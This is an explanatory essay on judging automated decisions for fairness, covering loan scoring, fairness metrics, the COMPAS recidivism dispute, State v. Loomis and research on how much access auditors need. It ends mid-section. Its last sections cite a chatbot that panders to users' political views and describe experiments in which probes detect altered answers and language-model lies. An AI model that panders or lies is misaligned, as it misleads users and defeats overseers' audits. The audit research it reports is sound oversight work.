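# Human review of automated decisions: what inputs and outputs can show about fairness

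## What a reviewer sees and what stays hidden

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a computer system's recommendation about someone before it takes effect. Banks do this with loan applications, employers with job applications, welfare offices with benefit claims, and courts with bail. It is usually called human-in-the-loop review when the person must look at each recommendation and can change it. A decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override. European Union law requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

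Reviewers usually see the facts that went into the system and the score, ranking, recommendation or text that came out. They rarely see the internal logic, meaning the rules, weights or computations that turn inputs into outputs. Two common claims are that inputs and outputs are enough to judge whether a system is fair, and that whoever controls the data controls the AI. Both claims can mean several things, so it helps to follow one application through a bank first.

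### One loan application

*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a paper on how people misread AI explanations, describes a simple lending system in its study materials. A customer asks a finance company for a higher credit limit. The company's model takes in six financial facts, including the share of available credit already in use, the months since the last credit application, the percentage of repayments made on time and the number of past loans. It returns a creditworthiness score from 0 to 100, and the customer needs at least 50 to be approved.

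Suppose a bank employee reviews a model's score for a loan application before the bank writes to the customer. The applicant has used 85 percent of her available credit, applied for another card two months ago and made 91 percent of her repayments on time. The employee sees these facts and can check them against the applicant's bank statements, but can't see how much weight the model gives each fact or how it combines them. The employee also sees the score, 44, and the cut-off, 50. The screen doesn't show how many people who score 44 go on to repay, or why someone at the bank chose a cut-off of 50 rather than 40.

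Some designs put more information on the reviewer's screen. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed system for assessing credit risk, shows the predicted probability of default together with SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact raised or lowered that prediction. It also shows relevant passages of the bank's lending policy, results from database queries and a written summary. It keeps these separate so that nobody mistakes a generated explanation for a model output or a bank rule. From this screen, an employee could learn that heavy credit use raised this applicant's predicted probability of default more than any other fact, but not how the model came to give heavy credit use so much weight.

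*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank scenario in which a loan officer makes the final decision. Before approving or overriding the model's output, the officer considers exceptional circumstances, such as a recent change of job or a temporary hardship. Review is most useful here because the officer may know something about the applicant that was not in the model's inputs. In the same scenario, a human can pause the whole system on discovering systemic bias, but to discover it the officer needs figures that no single application contains.

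Reviewers who can override a system may also choose not to. People tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Researchers had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and when a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The paper adds that employees may also go along with a system because they may have to answer for overriding it if it later turns out to have been right.

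### Training data and case data

The 44 depends on two kinds of data. Training data are the past examples from which the model learned, in this case a file of old loans and how they ended. Case data are the facts about one person that go into the finished model, in this case the six facts about the applicant. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction (European Commission, *Article 3*). It defines "training data" as data used to fit the system's learnable parameters, and "input data", its term for case data, as data the system uses to produce an output. The Open Data Institute (2023), a British non-profit, notes that developers also use data between these two stages, to test and benchmark the model.

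*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) describes this division as one between two algorithms. A "trainer" takes past examples and an objective, such as predicting who will default, and produces a "screener", which scores each new applicant. The bank employee deals only with the screener.

"Controlling the data" can therefore mean two different powers. The applicant who fills in the form and the credit bureau that supplies her record each have some control over case data, and either can change her score. Whoever controls the training data can influence the rule that scores everyone. Different organisations often hold these two powers. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys its model from a vendor is a deployer, and it holds the case data of all its customers but may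 never see the training data.

The law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity. None of the applicant's financial facts is a protected attribute, but some may be proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected attribute. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and so is the number of past loans if one ethnic group has historically had less access to credit.

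Fair-lending law in the United States has traditionally dealt with discrimination by scrutinising inputs. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) considers this approach untenable for algorithms. Gillis simulated algorithmic credit pricing on a rich set of mortgage data. Such data contain so many correlations, and machine learning is so flexible, that leaving race out of the inputs does not rule out its influence. Leaving it out can even do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants submit letters from racially biased teachers. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that students from one group do better than their letters suggest, and correct for it.

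### Three ways to measure fairness between groups

Checking whether the bank's model treats two groups equally requires counting people in each group. In this invented example, the bank tests the model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each group, who got their loans before the bank had the model. Because the bank lent to all of them, it knows who repaid, including those the model would have turned down.

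| Score and recommendation | What the borrower did | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more, approve | Repaid | 72 | 36 |
| 50 or more, approve | Defaulted | 8 | 4 |
| Below 50, decline | Repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Below 50, decline | Defaulted | 12 | 36 |
| All borrowers | | 100 | 100 |

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable output. The model approves 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 people in group A and 36 + 4 = 40 of the 100 in group B. The gap is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points.

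The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags. Here the trait is default, so the people without it are those who repaid. In group A, the model flagged 8 of the 80 people who repaid, or 10 percent. In group B, it flagged 24 of the 60 who repaid, or 40 percent, so a reliable borrower in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

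**Calibration** means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Among people who scored below 50, 12 of 20 in group A and 36 of 60 in group B defaulted, which is 60 percent in both groups. Among those who scored 50 or more, 8 of 80 in group A and 4 of 40 in group B defaulted, which is 10 percent in both. The model passes this check, though the check is coarse because it uses only two score bands.

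So the same model treats the two groups equally by one measure and unequally by the other two. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, made this kind of conflict famous. In the table, it arises because 40 people in group B defaulted and only 20 in group A. That difference is also why a parity gap does not settle whether anyone has discriminated. For Kleinberg and colleagues, the legal question is what caused the gap. It may come from the screening rule, the outcome the trainer had to predict, the choice of inputs, or disadvantages that arose long before anyone applied for a loan.

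A bank ordinarily can't find out which of the applicants it declines would have repaid, because it doesn't lend to them. A reviewer can calculate the parity gap from decisions and group membership alone, but the false positive rate also requires knowing whether declined applicants would have repaid. The bank has to estimate that or, as in the example, get it from older loans.

### Why each refusal can look reasonable

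Suppose the applicant who scored 44 belongs to group B. Six in ten people who score below 50 default, so refusing her is defensible, and it would be just as defensible if she belonged to group A. An employee could decline all 60 low-scoring applicants from group B this way and might never make a decision that a colleague would find odd. Yet 24 of those applicants would have repaid, compared with 8 of those refused in group A. No single file shows this disparity, because a rate describes the whole set of decisions. A reviewer would have to tally the decisions by group to see it, however carefully they read each file.

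The applicant is no better placed than the reviewer. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), a paper on reporting systems for algorithmic harm, begins with the question of how someone who is harmed could know whether the harm was isolated or part of a pattern. It proposes pooling individual reports, because the notions of fairness that people commonly accept, and that courts can use, apply to groups of cases.

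Human oversight includes reviewing individual decisions before they take effect and monitoring a running system over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these real-time and systemic oversight. In its medical examples, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, and a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the model over many tasks. The paper assigns group fairness to systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data from days or weeks.

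An audit is a systematic test of a system over many cases. The auditor can examine past decisions, or can test the system before release or on hypothetical cases. Cen and Alur (2024) call the second kind a prospective audit in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

American banks already divide the work in roughly this way. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed people who work on discrimination testing in lending. Everyone they interviewed at an institution under fair-lending law described a designated compliance unit, and almost all believed that regulators expected them to test their models, though testing methods varied widely. A bank may well employ people who know the figures in the table, even if the employee handling the file does not.

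What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the model. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier paper by Cen and Alur, defines black-box access as letting the auditor run the model *f* on any inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and observe the outputs *f*(*x*₁) to *f*(*x*ₙ), but nothing else. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, such as its code, weights or internal activity.

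By this definition, the bank employee has less than black-box access. The employee sees inputs and outputs only for customers who apply, and cannot resubmit an application with a different postcode to see whether the 44 changes. So "seeing inputs and outputs" may describe an employee with one file, an analyst with a table of past results, or an auditor who can query the model at will.

### The claim that inputs and outputs are enough

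The strongest case for judging a lending model by its inputs and outputs is that it affects people only through its outputs. On this view, if the model turns away reliable borrowers from one group at four times the rate of another, clean code does not lessen the harm to them. Anyone with enough inputs and outputs can measure the difference without the vendor's source code or trade secrets.

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the legal scholars Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that civil rights law is easier to apply to algorithms than to people, because an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and an investigator can measure its biases under controlled conditions. They discuss disparate impact, the American doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful, regardless of intent, if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. To make the initial showing, an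 investigator runs the model on a dataset, splits the outputs by race and measures the disparity. Kim and Eisler call the model's internal opacity "irrelevant" for this purpose. They point out that a hiring manager's mind is also opaque, and that courts developed the doctrine for such decision-makers.

On this account, plaintiffs lack information. Rejected applicants see their own result but not the distribution of results across groups, and many do not know that an algorithm was involved. Kim and Eisler would let testers submit synthetic applications, require firms to report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to see aggregate results but not source code. Investigators could also test alternative models, because several models may be equally accurate on the same data yet produce different decisions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity.

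The paper states two limits to its argument. The argument covers only disparities between groups, not other kinds of unfairness. And once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the company has to justify its practice. The inside of the model then matters again, because a company that cannot explain its own model will struggle to defend it.

Others reach a similar conclusion, with more conditions. Gillis wants agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending in the United States, to measure disparities in outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that finding out what an algorithm will do requires running it, not reading its code. They propose probing the outputs and examining the data. But their proposal depends on a law requiring firms to store the algorithm's training data and objective and open both to examination. An employee or auditor who sees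 only the running system has access to neither.

Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum for any auditor. It keeps proprietary technology private, it works for any type of model, and the auditor can be sure that the evidence comes from the system being tested. In an earlier paper, they observe that testing human recruiters the same way would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring and giving them a stack of applications, and that they might behave differently because they were being tested. Cen and Alur don't call black-box access sufficient in every context, since it doesn't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give such gaps more weight and conclude that access to a model's internals, and to related material such as documentation, allows substantially more scrutiny.

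### The claim that whoever controls the data controls the AI

The claim about data is based on how models are made. Nobody at the bank wrote the rule that produced the 44. A training procedure derived it from old loans and could only pick up patterns in those loans, including any prejudice that had influenced them. In its strongest form, the claim is that choosing the training examples amounts to choosing the rule, and the rest of the work is engineering.

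James Betker, then at OpenAI, came close to saying that in a blog post, jbetker (2023), *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. Betker had trained many generative models, which produce images or text. Betker noticed that, given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, models of different designs converged to the same point, and that large image generators built on quite different principles produced the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". The post reports a practitioner's impression without measurements, and it concerns generative models rather than credit scores.

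The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights makes a more modest version of the claim in *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019). It says that algorithms can only be as good as the data used to develop them, and that users need to know where those data come from and what is wrong with them. A developer could still build a bad algorithm with good data. The Open Data Institute argues that AI legislation should give data as much prominence as models, because how people govern, steward and share data will fundamentally shape AI.

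Betker and the two organisations all discuss what shapes a model. The claim that whoever controls the data controls the AI goes further, because it is about who can steer the model. To steer it, a person must know how changing the examples will change the outputs. It also matters who controls the data. If a bank bought its model, that is probably someone at the vendor or at the firm that supplied the vendor with records of old loans.

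## COMPAS: judging a secret court score by its results

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe (now equivant) designed it to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders, and some American courts later used it for bail and sentencing. The software uses facts from a defendant's criminal file and answers from an interview to calculate risk scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret, so a judge is in much the same position as the bank employee looking at a score of 44. Outsiders could still compare the scores with what defendants did next, and ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published such a comparison in May 2016.

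### ProPublica's test in Florida

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County because it is large, it used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found matching errors in 3.75 percent.

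The reporters counted a defendant as reoffending if he or she was arrested again within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gives for the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. After the reporters removed people with less than two years of records, 7,214 defendants remained. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

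| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-scored people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 805 (45 percent) had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite mistake was more common among white defendants. Nearly half of the white defendants who did reoffend had scored low.

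Northpointe disputed the conclusion that the tool was biased. It argued that the score was calibrated, so a judge reading it did not need to consider race. An article in The Washington Post (2016) gave evidence for this calibration. Among defendants who scored 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also close at each of the other nine levels. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

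### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's calibration figures describe the same defendants, and simple arithmetic connects them. It needs four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as higher risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
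- FPR is the false positive rate, here among people who do not reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the score flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them correctly. The other *N*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend, and the score wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR of them. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. This gives

*N*(1 − *p*) × FPR = *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

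and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) leaves

**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 600 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50 percent, so 300 people reoffend and the score flags 195 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so the score also flags 130 of the 300 people who don't reoffend, or about 43 percent. In the second group, the base rate is 40 percent, so 240 people reoffend and the score flags 156 of them. It also flags 104 of the 360 people who don't reoffend, or about 29 percent. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, a person who would not reoffend is about 50 percent more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

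Changing the score can shift this difference from one measure to another but can't remove it. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29 percent with the same FNR would raise its PPV to about 69 percent. A flag would then mean a 69 percent risk in one group and 60 percent in the other, so Northpointe's defence would no longer hold. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score produces no false alarms. The formula applies to a single cut-off, but *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan of a similar conflict for scores calibrated within each group.

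In Broward County, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. According to the formula, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed fewer Black reoffenders. Both differences arose because white defendants' scores clustered at the low end of the scale, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly across it. A single cut-off therefore flagged a larger share of Black defendants, both among those who would reoffend and among those who wouldn't.

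I would not read the formula as a verdict for Northpointe, though.

The base rates taken as given here are rates of arrest. ProPublica quotes a warning from a 2013 study of another risk tool that "systematic bias within the justice system may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, then the 51 percent figure overstates the difference in behaviour, and a score can match arrest rates perfectly while repeating that distortion. Court records include arrests but not the offences that police never noticed.

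### Trying to reconstruct the formula

ProPublica also used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to compare the scores of 6,172 defendants by race. It estimated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same gender with similar ages, prior crimes and later reoffending. For the score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77 percent.

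Unlike the error rates, these figures depend on the assumption that the regression describes the effect of age correctly. If it does not, it cannot separate race from age, and ProPublica had sorted defendants into just three age bands. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested that assumption by trying to work out part of the secret formula.

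They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for past violence, for work and education, and for past failures to comply with supervision. Higher ages lower the score, and higher subscale results raise it. Someone arrested for the first time, with the lowest possible result on each subscale, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide's formula were right, plotting these lowest scores against age would give a straight line.

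The plot showed a curve, and Rudin and colleagues estimated that each additional year of age lowers the raw violence score by 0.205 below the age of about 22, but by only 0.040 between about 35 and 48. (Northpointe later converts raw scores to a 1 to 10 scale.) By this estimate, age alone raises a 19-year-old's raw score about 0.7 above a 24-year-old's, but ProPublica's regression treated the two as the same age. Because race and age are correlated in the Broward data, the regression could attribute an effect of youth to race.

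Next, they subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions. With one machine-learning method, it lowered the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

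This is a serious objection to the regression, but it doesn't affect the 45 and 23 percent figures, because anyone can count those errors without knowing the formula. The reconstruction also has a large gap. By the paper's count, the general score uses 26 questionnaire items besides the two ages, and the researchers had only 4 of them. They lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. One COMPAS question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could easily be a proxy for race or class. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after age, and the researchers could not tell whether the rest was due to the missing answers, poor data or faulty calculation.

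The same difficulty arose with individual defendants. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. A clerk may have mistyped an answer, or the software may have been working as Northpointe intended. If Northpointe had published the formula, someone could have recalculated the score and found out.

Replying for the company, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza said that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that the researchers had mistaken it for a technical one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote these objections in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and answer that the formula is an equation, and that reporters or court staff could make the same mistake. The company's reply also seemed to them to confirm that COMPAS transforms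 age in some nonlinear way.

Another objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Part of their earlier result may therefore have come from guessing the wrong input, which is a risk in any reconstruction from outside. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant had objected to the claim that the risk score uses 137 inputs, because most of those questionnaire items assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them.

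Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. If so, the secrecy mainly affects defendants, their lawyers and independent researchers. An agency could check a disputed score, but the defendant would have to rely on the agency to do so.

### Two lenders with identical records

Better records would have helped Rudin and colleagues, but even complete ones might not have settled how the score worked. Hardt and colleagues studied "oblivious" tests, which use only people's scores, their group and their eventual outcomes. All the measures in the COMPAS dispute so far, apart from the regressions, are oblivious. They construct two situations that seem very different in fairness and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish them. Their example uses bell curves, but a smaller one with whole numbers works the same way.

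Two hypothetical lenders each have 90 applicants from group A and 90 from group B. Everyone in group A speaks the majority language at home, and nobody in group B does.

The *language lender* gives one point for speaking the majority language at home and one point for a clean payment record. Sixty applicants in group A and 30 in group B will repay. In both groups, two thirds of repayers and one third of defaulters have a clean record. So in group A, 40 repayers and 10 defaulters score 2, and 20 repayers and 20 defaulters score 1. In group B, 20 repayers and 20 defaulters score 1, and 10 repayers and 40 defaulters score 0.

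The *income lender* ignores language and payment records. It gives 0 points for a low income, 1 for a middle income and 2 for a high one. Whatever their group, 20 percent of low-income applicants repay, compared with 50 percent of middle-income applicants and 80 percent of high-income applicants. Group A has 50 people with high incomes and 40 with middle incomes, and group B has 40 with middle incomes and 50 with low incomes.

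Both lenders end up with this table:

| Score | Group A repaid | Group A defaulted | Group B repaid | Group B defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Every fairness measure calculated from the table must give the same result for both lenders. But if both approve anyone who scores at least 1, the language lender approves a group A applicant with a bad payment record and refuses a group B applicant with an equally bad one. The income lender treats any two people with the same income alike.

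Seeing the inputs may not help an auditor distinguish between the rules or the causal stories. Suppose every file lists language, payment record and income, and the income points always equal the language and payment points combined. Both rules then give every file the same score, and Hardt and colleagues show that either causal story still fits the data. An auditor who could submit an invented file, changing the language but not the income, would find out which rule a lender uses, but would still need assumptions about what causes what to learn why people repay.

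The difference matters when someone tries to correct the score. Subtracting one point from everyone in group A while keeping the same cut-off equalises the error rates. Each lender would then approve two thirds of repayers and one third of defaulters in both groups. For the language lender, this only cancels the point for language. For the income lender, it means refusing middle-income applicants from group A while approving those from group B, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". A reviewer with only the table can't tell which of these effects the correction would have.

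The racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates in Broward County could arise from a score that weighs age and criminal record the same way for everyone, or from one that uses answers about work and education as proxies for race. Someone who accepts the first kind of score but objects to the second can't judge COMPAS by its error rates alone.

### *State v. Loomis*

While ProPublica was collecting its data, a Wisconsin man named Eric Loomis was challenging COMPAS in court. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. The sentence was six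 years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. He also objected that using the score denied him an individualised sentence and took gender into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his history, and could have corrected any wrong answers or argued that other information showed the score to be inaccurate. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

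The court's reasoning works well for errors in case data, because a defendant knows how often police have arrested him and can spot a wrong number. The reasoning is much less helpful to a defendant whose answers are all correct but who suspects that the formula weights them wrongly.

In Broward County, ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. Northpointe had a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. Leaving gender out made the county's scores overstate women's risk relative to men's.

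The court did limit how judges may use the score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may use it as one factor in diverting offenders from prison, judging whether supervision is safe and setting its terms. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also carry four warnings about its accuracy:

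- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The opinion came out seven weeks after ProPublica's article and cites its analysis, while noting that Northpointe disputes it.

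It is hard to see what a judge should do with most of these warnings. They are reasons to trust the score less, but they don't show how much less, or whether the score for the person in court is too high or too low. A judge can't test during a sentencing hearing whether the tool is accurate for Wisconsin offenders. The warning about minorities is especially hard to act on. If a 7 means roughly the same risk of arrest for Black and white defendants, a judge who lowers Black defendants' scores makes them less accurate as predictions of arrest, but leaving the scores unchanged means accepting the unequal false positive rates.

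Secrecy also makes it difficult to combine the score with other information. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who doesn't know how many points come from age or criminal history can't weigh a new fact, such as progress in a drug treatment programme, on the same scale. A judge may also regard a defendant's youth as a reason for leniency, but youth probably raises a COMPAS score substantially, and the judge can't see how much of a score of 8 is due to age. The judge can ignore the score or largely defer to it, but can only guess how to adjust it.

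Loomis's own case suggests that a written warning can have little effect. His report already stated that the scores were not meant for deciding how harsh a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence, and the judge cited them when ruling out probation.

A judge can still compare the listed answers with the criminal record, which might catch a case like the defendant with 22 arrests and a score of 1. The judge can also explain the decision. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that a court considering COMPAS must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court could then see how the judge used the score, though neither court would know how the software had produced it.

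### COMPAS after the ruling

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin decision in place. That decision binds only Wisconsin's courts. The Wisconsin court wrote that new data or better tools may remove the concerns behind its warnings.

The company behind COMPAS, equivant, continues to defend it. CUNY's teaching case study *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* includes in its readings a 2024 equivant paper on "misconceptions" about the tool. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues reported that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would stop competitors from copying the published formula.

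COMPAS is also still used outside the courtroom. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, argues that such tools need continual revalidation because institutions and their populations change. It identifies the jail's previous validation as a 2020 study by Jackson and Mendoza. They appear to be the same two people who responded to Rudin and colleagues on the company's behalf.

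## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

The researchers who studied COMPAS worked from court records and couldn't submit an invented defendant to the software or look inside it. An auditor with legal powers or the company's cooperation might be able to do both, but companies and auditors often disagree about how much access to allow. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared what an auditor gains from deeper access to a model with the gains from asking it more questions or using more computing power. The results depended heavily on what the auditor was trying to find out.

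### The dispute over access

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. They argue that nothing else can replace tests of the finished model, because the same training data, training procedure or untrained model design could lead to many finished models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness.

Cen and Alur also see some value in examining how a company trained its model. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider the weighting.

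*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) focuses on what black-box tests miss. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so unusual failures can go unnoticed, and the result depends on which inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor also can't examine parts of a system separately, such as a language model and the filter that screens its answers. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

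Casper and colleagues illustrate what deeper access adds with a chatbot that panders to its users' political views. A black-box auditor can compare the answers it gives to self-described conservatives and liberals, but only in the conversations the auditor tries. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity can check whether that activity differs between the two kinds of user. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger reason to expect that the chatbot won't pander in other conversations either. They also want auditors to be able to retrain a model on a few examples, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove, and to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

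Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could cover what auditors learn.

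The two positions are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur also favour more access when an audit needs it. Neither paper measured how much access a given audit needs.

### How the experiment worked

Goyal and colleagues (Cen is an author of both papers) set up three audit tasks in which they already knew the right answers. In each task, a small neural network called a probe played the auditor. It took in whatever the auditor was allowed to see and returned a verdict. The researchers trained new probes over and over, varying three resources:

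- **Access** began with the model's output alone. The next level added the raw score behind a classifier's yes or no, or the probabilities behind a language model's words. Further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's computation, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** meant the number of queries, or of recorded replies in the case of language models.
- **Computing capacity** meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

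| | Fairness gap | Altered answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries or replies | 4–100 for each estimate | up to 1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 for each language model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | average error | AUROC | AUROC |

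AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen altered answer, or lie, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times, because results vary with the data drawn and with the probe's random starting point.

### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate a demographic parity gap. Each classifier took five inputs, including group membership, and output yes or no. The researchers trained each one on 5,000 invented cases. They penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps were known and tested them on 253 others.

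More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates, and access to the hidden layers improved them only slightly.

A parity gap depends only on the model's outputs for each group, so the auditor's main problem is having too few outputs.

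### Detecting altered answers

In the second task, the auditor submitted a case and the developer reported either the classifier's real answer or its answer to a different case. The probe had to detect which answer the developer had reported.

With yes-or-no answers alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" contains no information about the case that produced it, so the auditor would have to know already how the classifier treats that case. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the case that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, while a larger probe rarely helped.

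Access was decisive here, but it didn't make detection reliable. Even with all the gains combined, the average AUROC was only about 0.69. That average includes audits with a single query per classifier, which were close to guessing at every level of access, so auditors with more queries did better than the average. The results also depend on how the answers were altered. With a cruder alteration, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection.

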